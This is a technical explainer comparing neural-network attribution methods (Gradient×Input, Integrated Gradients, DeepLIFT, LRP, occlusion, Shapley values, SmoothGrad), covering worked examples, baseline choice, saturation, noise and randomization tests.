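DeepLIFT gets by with a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on the input and once on the baseline and record every unit's values. Suppose a ReLU's pre-activation is z′ for the baseline and z for the input, and its activation is h′ and h. The Rescale rule then backpropagates with

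(h − h′) / (z − z′)

in place of the ReLU's derivative. This ratio is the ReLU's average slope between the two pre-activations. Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and receive no score, and the input scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

In a network with one hidden layer, such as the example, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients always agree. Each pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the ReLU's average derivative on the line equals DeepLIFT's ratio. In deeper networks, they can differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares two networks that compute the same function:

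- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, f and g. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gives (3, −1) for both, the same as Gradient×Input, although the paper lists LRP as another method whose scores differ between the two networks.

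Occlusion, the most direct method, sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and measures how far the output falls. Ancona and colleagues point out that this drop is also the feature's change multiplied by an average slope, taken as only that feature moves between its baseline and actual values. The computation required grows with the number of features, and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Many researchers therefore cover patches of the image, but the patch size affects the result. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches produced a heatmap that focused on the main subject.

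Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. In attribution, all features start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order. For n features, an exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of actual and baseline values, which is about a million for 20 features. Sampling a few orders takes less computation, but a single order for a 100 × 100 image, with each pixel as a feature, still takes 10,000 runs of the network.

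Occlusion and Shapley values need only the network's outputs, so they also work for models without usable gradients. Both methods run the network on altered inputs, which, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, are typically unlike the training data. The straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients also passes through unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs dimmed to 5% of their brightness.

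### The example network

For the example network at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the output rises from 3 at the baseline to 5. The methods divide that rise as follows:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 5 | −3 | 2 |

The first three methods agree because no ReLU switches on or off along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the gradient stays at (2, −4).

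Occlusion gives x₁ a score of only 4 because h₃ becomes active before x₁ reaches zero. The scores sum to 0 rather than 2 because occlusion measures each feature's effect separately, without requiring the effects to add up to the total.

The Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If x₁ changes first, the output goes from 3 to 9 and then to 5, so x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −4. If x₂ changes first, the output goes from 3 to 1 and then to 5, so x₂ contributes −2 and x₁ contributes 4. The effect of x₂ is smaller in the second order because h₃ is active while x₂ changes.

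The agreement between the first three methods is a matter of which input we chose. At (1, 3) the output is 0, so the scores have to account for a fall of 3 from the baseline:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Occlusion | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| Shapley values | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3 |

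h₁ switches off halfway along the straight line to this point, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is −2 in the first half and 1 in the second. Gradient×Input applies the final slope of 1 to the whole distance of 3 and gives x₂ a score of +3. All the other methods give x₂ a negative score, and setting x₂ to zero would indeed raise the output from 0 to 5.

### Saturation and thresholds

The error is largest when the output has stopped responding to a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

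y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the ReLU is inactive and the derivative is zero, so Gradient×Input gives x a score of 0, even though increasing x from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called the saturation problem.

LRP-0 also gives 0, because the inactive ReLU contributes nothing and the output relevance of 1 goes entirely to the constant 1. LRP-0 can therefore fail this way in a ReLU network, although *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claims that LRP, like DeepLIFT, avoids the failure by using a baseline.

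Integrated Gradients assigns x an attribution of 1, because the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages 0.5 over a distance of 2. DeepLIFT compares the ReLU at the baseline and at the input. Its pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the changes is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 in x again gives 1. Occlusion and the Shapley value also give 1, because x is the only feature.

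Occlusion can fail in the same way when there are two inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network equivalent to y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), either input alone keeps the output at 1, so removing one does not change it. Occlusion and Gradient×Input both give (0, 0), whereas Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). The same problem may arise with a photograph of two dogs if either dog alone is enough for a high score.

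Gradient×Input can also give a score far too large. For y = ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 but the derivative is 1, so x scores 10.1 and the bias scores −10. At x = 9.9, the output and both scores are 0. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give x a score equal to the output, which is 0.1 at x = 10.1 and 0 at x = 9.9.

These examples show that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is not equivalent to Gradient×Input in general, although Nielsen and colleagues write that it is. The two agree in a ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero, because every unit is then zero at the baseline and DeepLIFT's ratio becomes h/z, which for a ReLU is the derivative.

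### Features that act together

The methods that handle saturation still disagree about interactions. Consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) the output is 1. With a zero baseline, the scores are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

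The output would be zero if either input were removed, so a score of 0 for x₂ is hard to defend if the question is which inputs the output requires. But small changes to x₂ have no effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* discusses this case and calls a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

Shrikumar and colleagues consider the Rescale rule's answer misleading and propose another rule, RevealCancel. At each nonlinearity, it separates the positive changes entering a unit from the negative ones, then averages each group's effect with and without the other group. This average is a Shapley value for two players. For the minimum, RevealCancel gives 0.5 to each input. Shrikumar and colleagues also warn that RevealCancel can pass scores to noise that does not activate a unit, where the Rescale rule would correctly pass on nothing.

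*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* tries to settle the choice by axioms. It lists four:

- Networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- A feature on which the function does not depend scores zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- The scores satisfy completeness.

Gradient×Input satisfies all of these except completeness. According to the paper, only path methods satisfy all four. A path method adds up the gradient along a path from baseline to input, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy the same axioms, so the axioms are not enough to choose between them and Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*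 that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove new uniqueness results, using different sets of axioms to single out Integrated Gradients within a restricted class of methods.

### The missed DNA pattern

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues ran an experiment on artificial DNA sequences of 200 bases to show that these failures affect trained networks. The positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, and the negative ones contained only one of these patterns, once or twice. A convolutional network trained to separate the two classes reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.907, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

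They then compared the scores for each base in a sequence that the network had classified correctly. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but Gradient×Input gave GATA low scores. A network that didn't use GATA could not reliably distinguish a positive sequence from one with only CAGATG, so the low scores are almost certainly a fault of the explanation.

LRP-0 would have missed GATA too. The network used parametric ReLUs, which multiply negative pre-activations by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. Their output still equals the pre-activation times the derivative, which is the only property the proof of equality requires. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often, since the paper plots only one sequence.

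The 2017 paper includes a larger simulation that uses binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both patterns, a quarter had neither, and the rest had one. For the output that detects both patterns, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, which suggests that the interaction between the patterns caused the error, as in the minimum example, rather than saturation alone.

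Another fault affected only the gradient-based products. As the match to a pattern improved, Gradient×Input scores jumped at a certain strength, which is the threshold effect seen with ReLU(x − 10), and hardly rose after that. A weak match could therefore score nearly as high as a strong one.

The same researchers also compared the methods on handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase in order to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel did best. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Gradient×Input, from which the researchers infer that saturation and threshold effects are not common on this dataset.

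### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values avoid saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, so their scores depend on the baseline. If both inputs to the example network are typically 2, we can compare the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (2, 2). The output at the baseline is −1, so the scores must account for a rise of 6. All four methods give 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. With a zero baseline, every method gave x₂ a negative score. Its score is now positive because its value of 1 is below the baseline of 2, and lowering x₂ raises the output.

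Each answer is correct for its own comparison, and neither the network nor the input determines which comparison to make. Gradient×Input also has a baseline, which is implicitly zero. Multiplying the gradient by (x − x′) instead of x makes the baseline explicit, and in the example this also gives 2 and 4. Shrikumar and colleagues used this version in their 2017 DNA simulation, with the average frequency of each base as the baseline, so that all methods used the same baseline.

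Ancona and colleagues encoded the background of their handwritten digits as −1 and the strokes as 1. A zero baseline then represents a grey image, so a background pixel can get a high score for being black instead of grey. With a baseline of −1, every background pixel would score zero under Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values, even where an empty space distinguishes one digit from another.

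Ancona and colleagues note that most networks can't process an input with a feature missing, so researchers have to simulate its absence with a value that might also occur as a real observation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because an image of an object with a tiny adversarial change can also have a score of zero for that object's class. Black images and images of random noise both meet these conditions but can produce different attributions.

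Averaging over many baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Koenen and Wright describe two such methods, Expected Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP, which extends DeepLIFT and approximates Shapley values. The scores then account for the difference between the output for x and the average output over the baselines. The user still has to choose the set of baselines, and a larger set requires more computation.

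Some applications have a natural baseline. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) score components of language models by pairing each prompt with a contrasting one and using a component's activation on the contrasting prompt as its baseline.

### The Sensitivity-n test

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that covers single features, whole inputs and everything in between. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set sum to the drop in output when all n features are set to zero. For the example network at (3, 1), the comparison looks like this:

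| Features set to zero | Drop in output | Gradient×Input | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| x₂ | −4 | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated Gradients always satisfies Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features, because Sensitivity-n is then the same as completeness with a zero baseline. DeepLIFT does too, unless the network multiplies activations together. Gradient×Input is not guaranteed to satisfy Sensitivity-n for any n, although it does for both features together in this example.

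No set of scores can match all three rows, because the first two require scores of 4 and −4, which sum to 0, and the third requires a sum of 2. Ancona and colleagues use this argument to prove that the methods they compare all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. If removing two features together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, any method that assigns one score per feature fails Sensitivity-n for n = 1 or n = 2.

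Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains a pair of interacting features, which is not quite true. The function ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) is nonlinear, but its inputs do not interact. At (3, 3), occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give (2, 2) and pass for every n, while Gradient×Input gives (3, 3) and fails. No method can pass for every n when features interact, but a nonlinear response to a single feature is enough to make Gradient×Input fail.

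Since perfect scores are out of reach, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each input they drew 100 random sets of features at each of several sizes, from one feature up to about 80% of them. They computed the correlation between the summed scores and the drop in output, and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), ImageNet photographs (with the network Inception V3) and film reviews (IMDB). The main findings were:

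- Occlusion did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were better suited to larger sets and gave very similar results, except on a recurrent network that multiplies activations.
- In some cases, such as a digit classifier with tanh units, Gradient×Input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did.
- On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong.
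- On film reviews, a shallow ReLU network behaved almost linearly. All methods gave the same scores there, and the correlation was close to its maximum for nearly every set size.

DeepLIFT's scores can fail to sum to the change in output when a network multiplies activations. Take ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (3, 1), where the output is 2 and the output at zero is 0. The version that Ancona and colleagues tested uses the ordinary derivative for the multiplication and gives both inputs a score of 2, for a total of 4. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2. The first DeepLIFT paper included a separate rule for products. With zero baseline values, that rule assigns half of the product to each factor, as the half rule in LRP for transformers does.

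Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP for capturing the joint effect of many features. Their advice on LRP needs qualifying because their version of it is the same as Gradient×Input on a ReLU network.

The test also ignores scale because it measures a correlation, so doubling every correct score would not change the result. Random sets of pixels rarely cover a whole object, and setting them to zero produces speckled images unlike those in the training data. A method might do well on such images and still give the wrong effect for removing an entire object.

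### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

On linear models, the choice of method is mostly a matter of convenience. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes a linear classifier with 32,768 features, for which even exact Shapley values are practical to compute. Integrated Gradients needs no numerical integration on a linear model, because it equals the gradient times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline.

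Differences appear in deeper ReLU networks. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained networks with four hidden layers on artificial tables of 20 features, most of which were pure noise. Because he had written the rules that generated the labels, he could calculate how much each feature should matter and compare that with each method's ranking. The comparison included SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The table shows rank correlations with the calculated importance, where 1 is a perfect match, and the approximate computing time per dataset:

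| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 s |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 s |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 15 s |

Integrated Gradients took about 200 times as long as Gradient×Input and was hardly better on the two nonlinear tasks. SHAP was better than Gradient×Input on all three tasks but took more than 3,000 times as long. Katakam's own method multiplies the gradient by a matrix that suppresses directions in which gradients were small across the training data. The method had the highest rank correlation on every task and took at most 0.1 seconds.

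These numbers are an imperfect measure of how faithfully each method explains the network. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defines the correct answer as input times gradient, computed on the true rule rather than the trained network. Gradient×Input still did worse than SHAP, probably because the network's gradient differs from the rule's. If the network has learned to rely on noise features, an explanation that gives them high scores is faithful to the network, but this benchmark would count it as an error. The rankings also ignore the sign of the attribution scores.

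Katakam ran a second comparison on real data about income and credit card defaults. He replaced the features with the highest average scores by their mean values, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.3942 for Gradient×Input on the income data, 0.3940 for Integrated Gradients and 0.3974 for SHAP. On the credit data, the figures were 0.3834, 0.3813 and 0.3755. Differences this small give little reason to use a slower method, at least for ranking features across a whole dataset.

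The differences are larger in image networks. *DeepFaith* (2025), which also proposes its own method, ranks explanation methods on ten measures of faithfulness and averages the ranks, so lower numbers are better. On one medical-image task, Gradient×Input ranked slightly ahead of a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many baselines (5.7 against 6.9). On two other medical-image tasks, it ranked far behind (12.3 against 7.3, and 12.2 against 5.6).

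## Failures as an explanation of a prediction

A Gradient×Input score can mislead even without saturation, when the output changes at a constant rate as the input is reduced to zero. The problems come from multiplying by the input, from the data and from the gradient itself. LRP-0 has the same weaknesses on a ReLU network.

### Dependence on the zero point

A new encoding of the data can change the scores without changing what the network does. Suppose we add 1 to both inputs of the example network and subtract from each bias whatever the shift adds to that unit's pre-activation. The shift cancels in x₁ − x₂ and in −x₁ + x₂, so only h₂ needs a new bias:

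h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

The input (3, 1) becomes (4, 2). The hidden activations stay at 3, 4 and 0, the output stays at 5 and the gradient stays at (2, −4), but the scores change:

| Encoding | x₁ | x₂ | Biases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| Shifted by (1, 1) | 8 | −8 | 5 | 5 |

Each input score changes by the shift times the derivative, and the bias scores offset the total change. As long as no derivative is zero, we can choose a shift that produces any input scores we like. For example, shifting both inputs by −3.5 turns (3, 1) into (−0.5, −2.5) and gives scores of −1 and 10, which reverses both signs.

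*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* proposes that explanations should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that a transformation of the inputs that does not affect the model should not affect the heatmap. The researchers trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They adjusted the first layer's biases to get an equivalent network for pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate and had identical plain gradients, but their Gradient×Input heatmaps differed. In the first encoding, background pixels are 0, so they score 0. In the second, background pixels are −1, so each scores the negative of its derivative, while the brightest stroke pixels are 0 and score 0.

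Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed the same test, as did LRP. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a uniform image at the darkest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifts with the data. The researchers then added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant. A uniform baseline cannot match a shift that differs between pixels, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of Gradient×Input, LRP and every version of Integrated Gradients they tried. They also chose a hand-drawn cat as the target heatmap for a digit and calculated the shift that would produce it.

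These results are less serious than they look, because the shift also changes what zero represents. An input of (0, 0) in the new encoding corresponds to (−1, −1) in the old one, so the two sets of scores are relative to different reference points. If we state the baseline and shift it with the data, the scores agree again: (4 − 1) × 2 = 6 and (2 − 1) × (−4) = −4. The practical danger is that users of Gradient×Input rarely choose the zero point deliberately and instead accept whatever a preprocessing step produces. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* recommends normalising the data, which removes the effect of a constant shift but not of every transformation.

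Rescaling an input does not change the product, but shifting it does. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius. At 20 °C, the temperature's score is 40. In tenths of a degree, the value is 200 and the derivative falls from 2 to 0.2, so the score is still 40. In kelvins, the value is 293.15 and the derivative is still 2, so the score is 586.3.

### Features whose value is zero

Gradient×Activation gives any input of zero a score of zero, whatever the derivative with respect to that input. At (3, 0), the example network outputs 9, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is −4. If x₂ is usually 2, its unusually low value has raised the output from 1 to 9, but its score is still zero.

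This failure matters for images with a background of zeros. Kindermans and colleagues discuss a handwritten 4. The empty space between the two upright strokes at the top helps distinguish it from a 9, and the empty space at the bottom helps distinguish it from an 8. The plain gradient marked both spaces as important. LRP-0 put almost all its relevance on the strokes, for this digit and the others in the comparison.

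Gradient×Input measures departures from zero, so a pixel that is already zero gets a score of zero. Methods with an explicit baseline likewise give zero to any feature at its baseline value. Gradient×Input therefore cannot answer a question people often have about a 4, which is whether the absence of a stroke matters. A user who suspects that an absence matters should choose a baseline in which the feature is present. With a baseline of 2 for x₂ in the example above, the score is (0 − 2) × (−4) = 8, the full effect. The plain gradient can also help, since it can be nonzero when the input is zero.

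### Distractors

Some inputs are useful to a model only because they help it to remove noise from other inputs. Imagine two microphones. The first records a speaker and the hum of a machine, and the second records only the hum. A model that wants the speaker's signal can subtract one recording from the other:

- x₁ = signal + noise
- x₂ = noise
- y = x₁ − x₂

With a signal of 1 and noise of 10, the inputs are 11 and 10 and the output is 1. Gradient×Input scores them 11 and −10, although x₂ contains none of the signal. If the noise is −10 instead, the inputs are −9 and −10, the output is still 1, and the scores are −9 and 10. The signs of the scores change with the noise even though the output does not depend on it.

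Kindermans and colleagues explain why trained models behave like this. They describe the data as a signal multiplied by a pattern, which is how the signal appears in each input, plus noise with patterns of its own. In the microphone example, the signal's pattern is (1, 0) and the noise's pattern is (1, 1). A linear model that recovers the signal needs weights whose dot product is 1 with the signal's pattern and 0 with the noise's pattern. Only the weights (1, −1) satisfy both conditions. The weight on x₂ cancels noise, so neither the weight nor its product with x₂ locates the signal. Researchers who analyse brain recordings with linear models had already learned not to interpret weights as showing where a signal originates.

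LRP-0 makes no allowance for noise in the data. Kindermans and colleagues propose estimating the signal's pattern from data instead, by measuring how each input varies with the unit's output. A score is then the weight times the pattern times the output. When signal and noise are uncorrelated, x₁ rises by 1 for each unit of output and x₂ does not change on average, which gives these results:

| Method | x₁, noise 10 | x₂, noise 10 | x₁, noise −10 | x₂, noise −10 |
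|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient×Input | 11 | −10 | −9 | 10 |
| Weight × pattern × output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues tested this effect in a trained classifier of handwritten digits with 200 hidden ReLUs. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.8 to images whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp without noise and worsened as it increased. The plain gradient was noisy from the start but changed little, which suggests that the network kept using the same pixels. Heatmaps from two new rules, one based on estimated patterns, also changed less than those from LRP-0.

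The researchers attribute part of the initial crispness to background pixels that are exactly zero, which get a score of zero whatever their gradient. When noise makes those pixels nonzero, their gradients show up in the heatmap. The experiment is weak evidence about distractors specifically, since independent noise in each pixel gives the network little to subtract. The researchers also compared only a few heatmaps by eye, with no numerical measure of quality, and call the evaluation preliminary.

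The main reply to the objection is that Gradient×Input describes the model's computation, not the data. The microphone model subtracts 10, and setting x₂ to zero would raise its output from 1 to 11, as the score of −10 implies. A pattern-based score depends on both the model and the data, so the same model can get different explanations for the same input if the noise in its training data was different.

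This reply explains what the score means, but the score is still easy to misread. A reader who sees −10 for x₂ may conclude that the second recording is evidence against a signal, when it actually corrects the first. Two remedies avoid this and stay faithful to the model. One is to score the two inputs as a group, which gives 11 − 10 = 1. The other is to compare the input with a baseline that has the same noise but no signal, (10, 10). The input differs from this baseline by 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and the scores are also 1 and 0.

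Kindermans and colleagues also cite work by Montavon and others that found noise decreases in higher layers. They conclude that LRP-0 is more reliable for decomposing an output over high-level units than over raw, noisy inputs.

### Noisy gradients in deep networks

A deep network can bend its output many times over a short distance, and each bend changes the gradient. Two ReLUs are enough for a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1:

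t(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½)

If we apply t ten times in a row, the result has 1,024 straight pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. The output still stays between 0 and 1. Two nearby inputs on either side of a bend give:

| x | Output | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2997 | 0.893 | 306.9 | 0.893 |
| 0.2999 | 0.902 | −307.1 | 0.902 |

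The outputs are almost equal, but the Gradient×Input scores have opposite signs and are more than 300 times as large as the outputs.

This network is extreme by design, but a milder form of the problem is common. A 2017 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues named it shattered gradients. In ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks, the gradients at neighbouring inputs resemble each other less as depth increases, until they look like white noise. Skip connections slow this down considerably. Binder and colleagues also cite measurements in which gradient noise grows with depth.

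Multiplying by the input does not remove the noise in the gradient. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so if their derivatives jump between positive and negative, their scores do too.

The best-known remedy, SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the explanation over many copies of the input with random noise added. For the gradient, the formula is

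(1/N) · Σₙ ∇f(x + noiseₙ)

where N is the number of copies. Binder and colleagues point out that the error of such an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

In the example network, the gradient jumps from (2, −4) to (0, −2) as the input crosses the line x₂ = x₁. Adding a little noise to copies of the input (3, 3) puts about half of them on each side, and the average gradient is (1, −3). Multiplying it by the input gives scores of 3 and −9, halfway between the scores on either side of the line. As the input moves across the line, the smoothed scores change gradually instead of jumping.

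The average gradient is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the noise, which can differ greatly from the original. If we smooth the ten-fold t(x) with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the noisy copies of the input fall on dozens of rising and falling pieces, whose slopes cancel. The score at 0.2999 is then close to 0, although the output is 0.902 there and 0 at x = 0, so smoothing removes the input's contribution from the score along with the noise in the gradient.

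SmoothGrad does not change the zero point. When *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* applied SmoothGrad to Gradient×Input, the heatmaps still depended on how the digits were encoded.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the paper that describes attribution as a two-player game, tests how steady heatmaps are under noise. It adds uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 to the preprocessed pixel values of 200 photographs and measures how much the heatmaps change, as a fraction of their original magnitude. On the ReLU network VGG-16, the average change was 0.947 for the gradient, 0.918 for LRP-ε, 0.523 for SmoothGrad and 0.398 for LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1. These figures ignore changes of sign because the measure uses absolute scores. The paper does not test Gradient×Input. The closest method it tests is LRP-ε, which would give the same scores at ε = 0 but here uses ε = 0.5. LRP-ε was barely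 steadier than the gradient, so Gradient×Input is unlikely to do much better.

An unsteady explanation can still be correct. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes this point about weather and climate models, where a small disturbance near a tipping point can have a large effect and a faithful explanation should change accordingly. This argument supports the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but it is weaker support for Gradient×Input, which multiplies the local slope by the whole distance to zero. In the ten-fold t(x), the slope of −1,024 at 0.2999 is correct, but it holds for less than a thousandth of the way to zero.

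### Resemblance to the image

Multiplying the gradient by the input image copies some of the image into the heatmap. A viewer who recognises a dog in the heatmap may conclude that the network recognised the dog, even if the outline came from the image.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't reveal much about what the network had learned.

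A short calculation shows that the product with the input is bound to do badly on one version of the test. Take an image in which a share p of the pixels is zero, and multiply it by two random gradients that have nothing to do with each other. The zero pixels tie for last place in both heatmaps. If the order of the remaining pixels is random, the rank correlation between the absolute scores is

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

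With 80% of the pixels at zero, as in a typical handwritten digit, this comes to 0.98, even though the gradients are uncorrelated. But the signed scores are uncorrelated, because the random gradients give the scores of nonzero pixels independent signs. Discarding signs, as many heatmaps do, therefore makes the resemblance much stronger.

Photographs contain few exact zeros after preprocessing, but the effect persists because large pixel values still tend to produce large scores. If pixel values and derivatives follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, the logarithms of the absolute scores from two unrelated gradients have a correlation of 0.5. Each logarithm is the sum of a pixel term, which both heatmaps share, and a gradient term, which has the same variance but is independent between the heatmaps.

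*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the randomization test on 565 photographs. After the researchers had re-initialized every convolutional and fully connected layer of each network, the rank correlations between the old and new absolute scores were:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
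| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.224 | not tested |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP-ε all multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline. On VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, they retained far more of the original heatmap than the gradient did. On ResNet-50 the gap was small, and SmoothGrad, which does not multiply this way, fell within their range. So the multiplication is a likely cause of the resemblance, but not the only one.

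Binder, Weber and colleagues criticised this kind of test in 2023. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, they argued that similarity scores can stay deceptively high when weights are randomized from the top down, because structure from the input and the sizes of activations survive. The lower layers compute the same activations as before until they are randomized too, so an explanation that uses activations will reflect them.

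For a linear model without a bias, Gradient×Input gives exact contributions. If we randomize the weights, inputs of zero still contribute nothing, and an image with 80% zeros produces the same correlation of 0.98 as above. Correct scores would therefore fail a test based on absolute values. Passing the test does not make a method faithful either, since the plain gradient passes easily but does not measure contributions.

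The test does rule out citing a heatmap's outline of an object as evidence that the trained network relied on that object, if a random network produces a similar outline. Sixt and colleagues' objection to other LRP rules is more damaging, but it does not apply to LRP-0.

*Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths through the network and measures how far apart two such distributions are, separately from how similar their heatmaps look. For both the gradient and LRP-αβ, the distributions moved apart as soon as the first layer was randomized, and the distance levelled off near that between two unrelated random networks. The heatmaps could still remain similar. Across individual photographs, the rank correlation between path distance and heatmap similarity never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. Much of the information about the weights is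 evidently lost when the paths that end at each pixel are added up. The researchers concede that this does not make such a heatmap useful for finding faults in a model, since the user sees only the sums.

### A comparison on photographs

The same study also measured how well heatmaps locate objects and how well they identify the pixels that support the output. The photographs come from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an outline for each object. The researchers chose each method's settings on 50 separate photographs before testing on the 565. For locating objects, they measured the share of the absolute scores that fell inside the outline. For the effect on the output, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour and recorded the class's logit as they went. The results for VGG-16 were:

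| Method | Share of scores on the object (higher is better) | Average logit over the first 20% of removals (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.522 | 10.96 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 9.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.542 | 9.32 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 0.613 | 8.61 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.639 | 8.17 |

LRP-ε did best of these methods on both measures, but this result may not carry over to its close relative Gradient×Input, which corresponds to ε = 0, because the larger ε did better than the smaller one. The advantage could come from ε weakening the signal through units with small pre-activations, which may remove some of the gradient noise described above. Multiplying by the input is not enough to explain the advantage, because Integrated Gradients does that too and had the worst result on the removal test.

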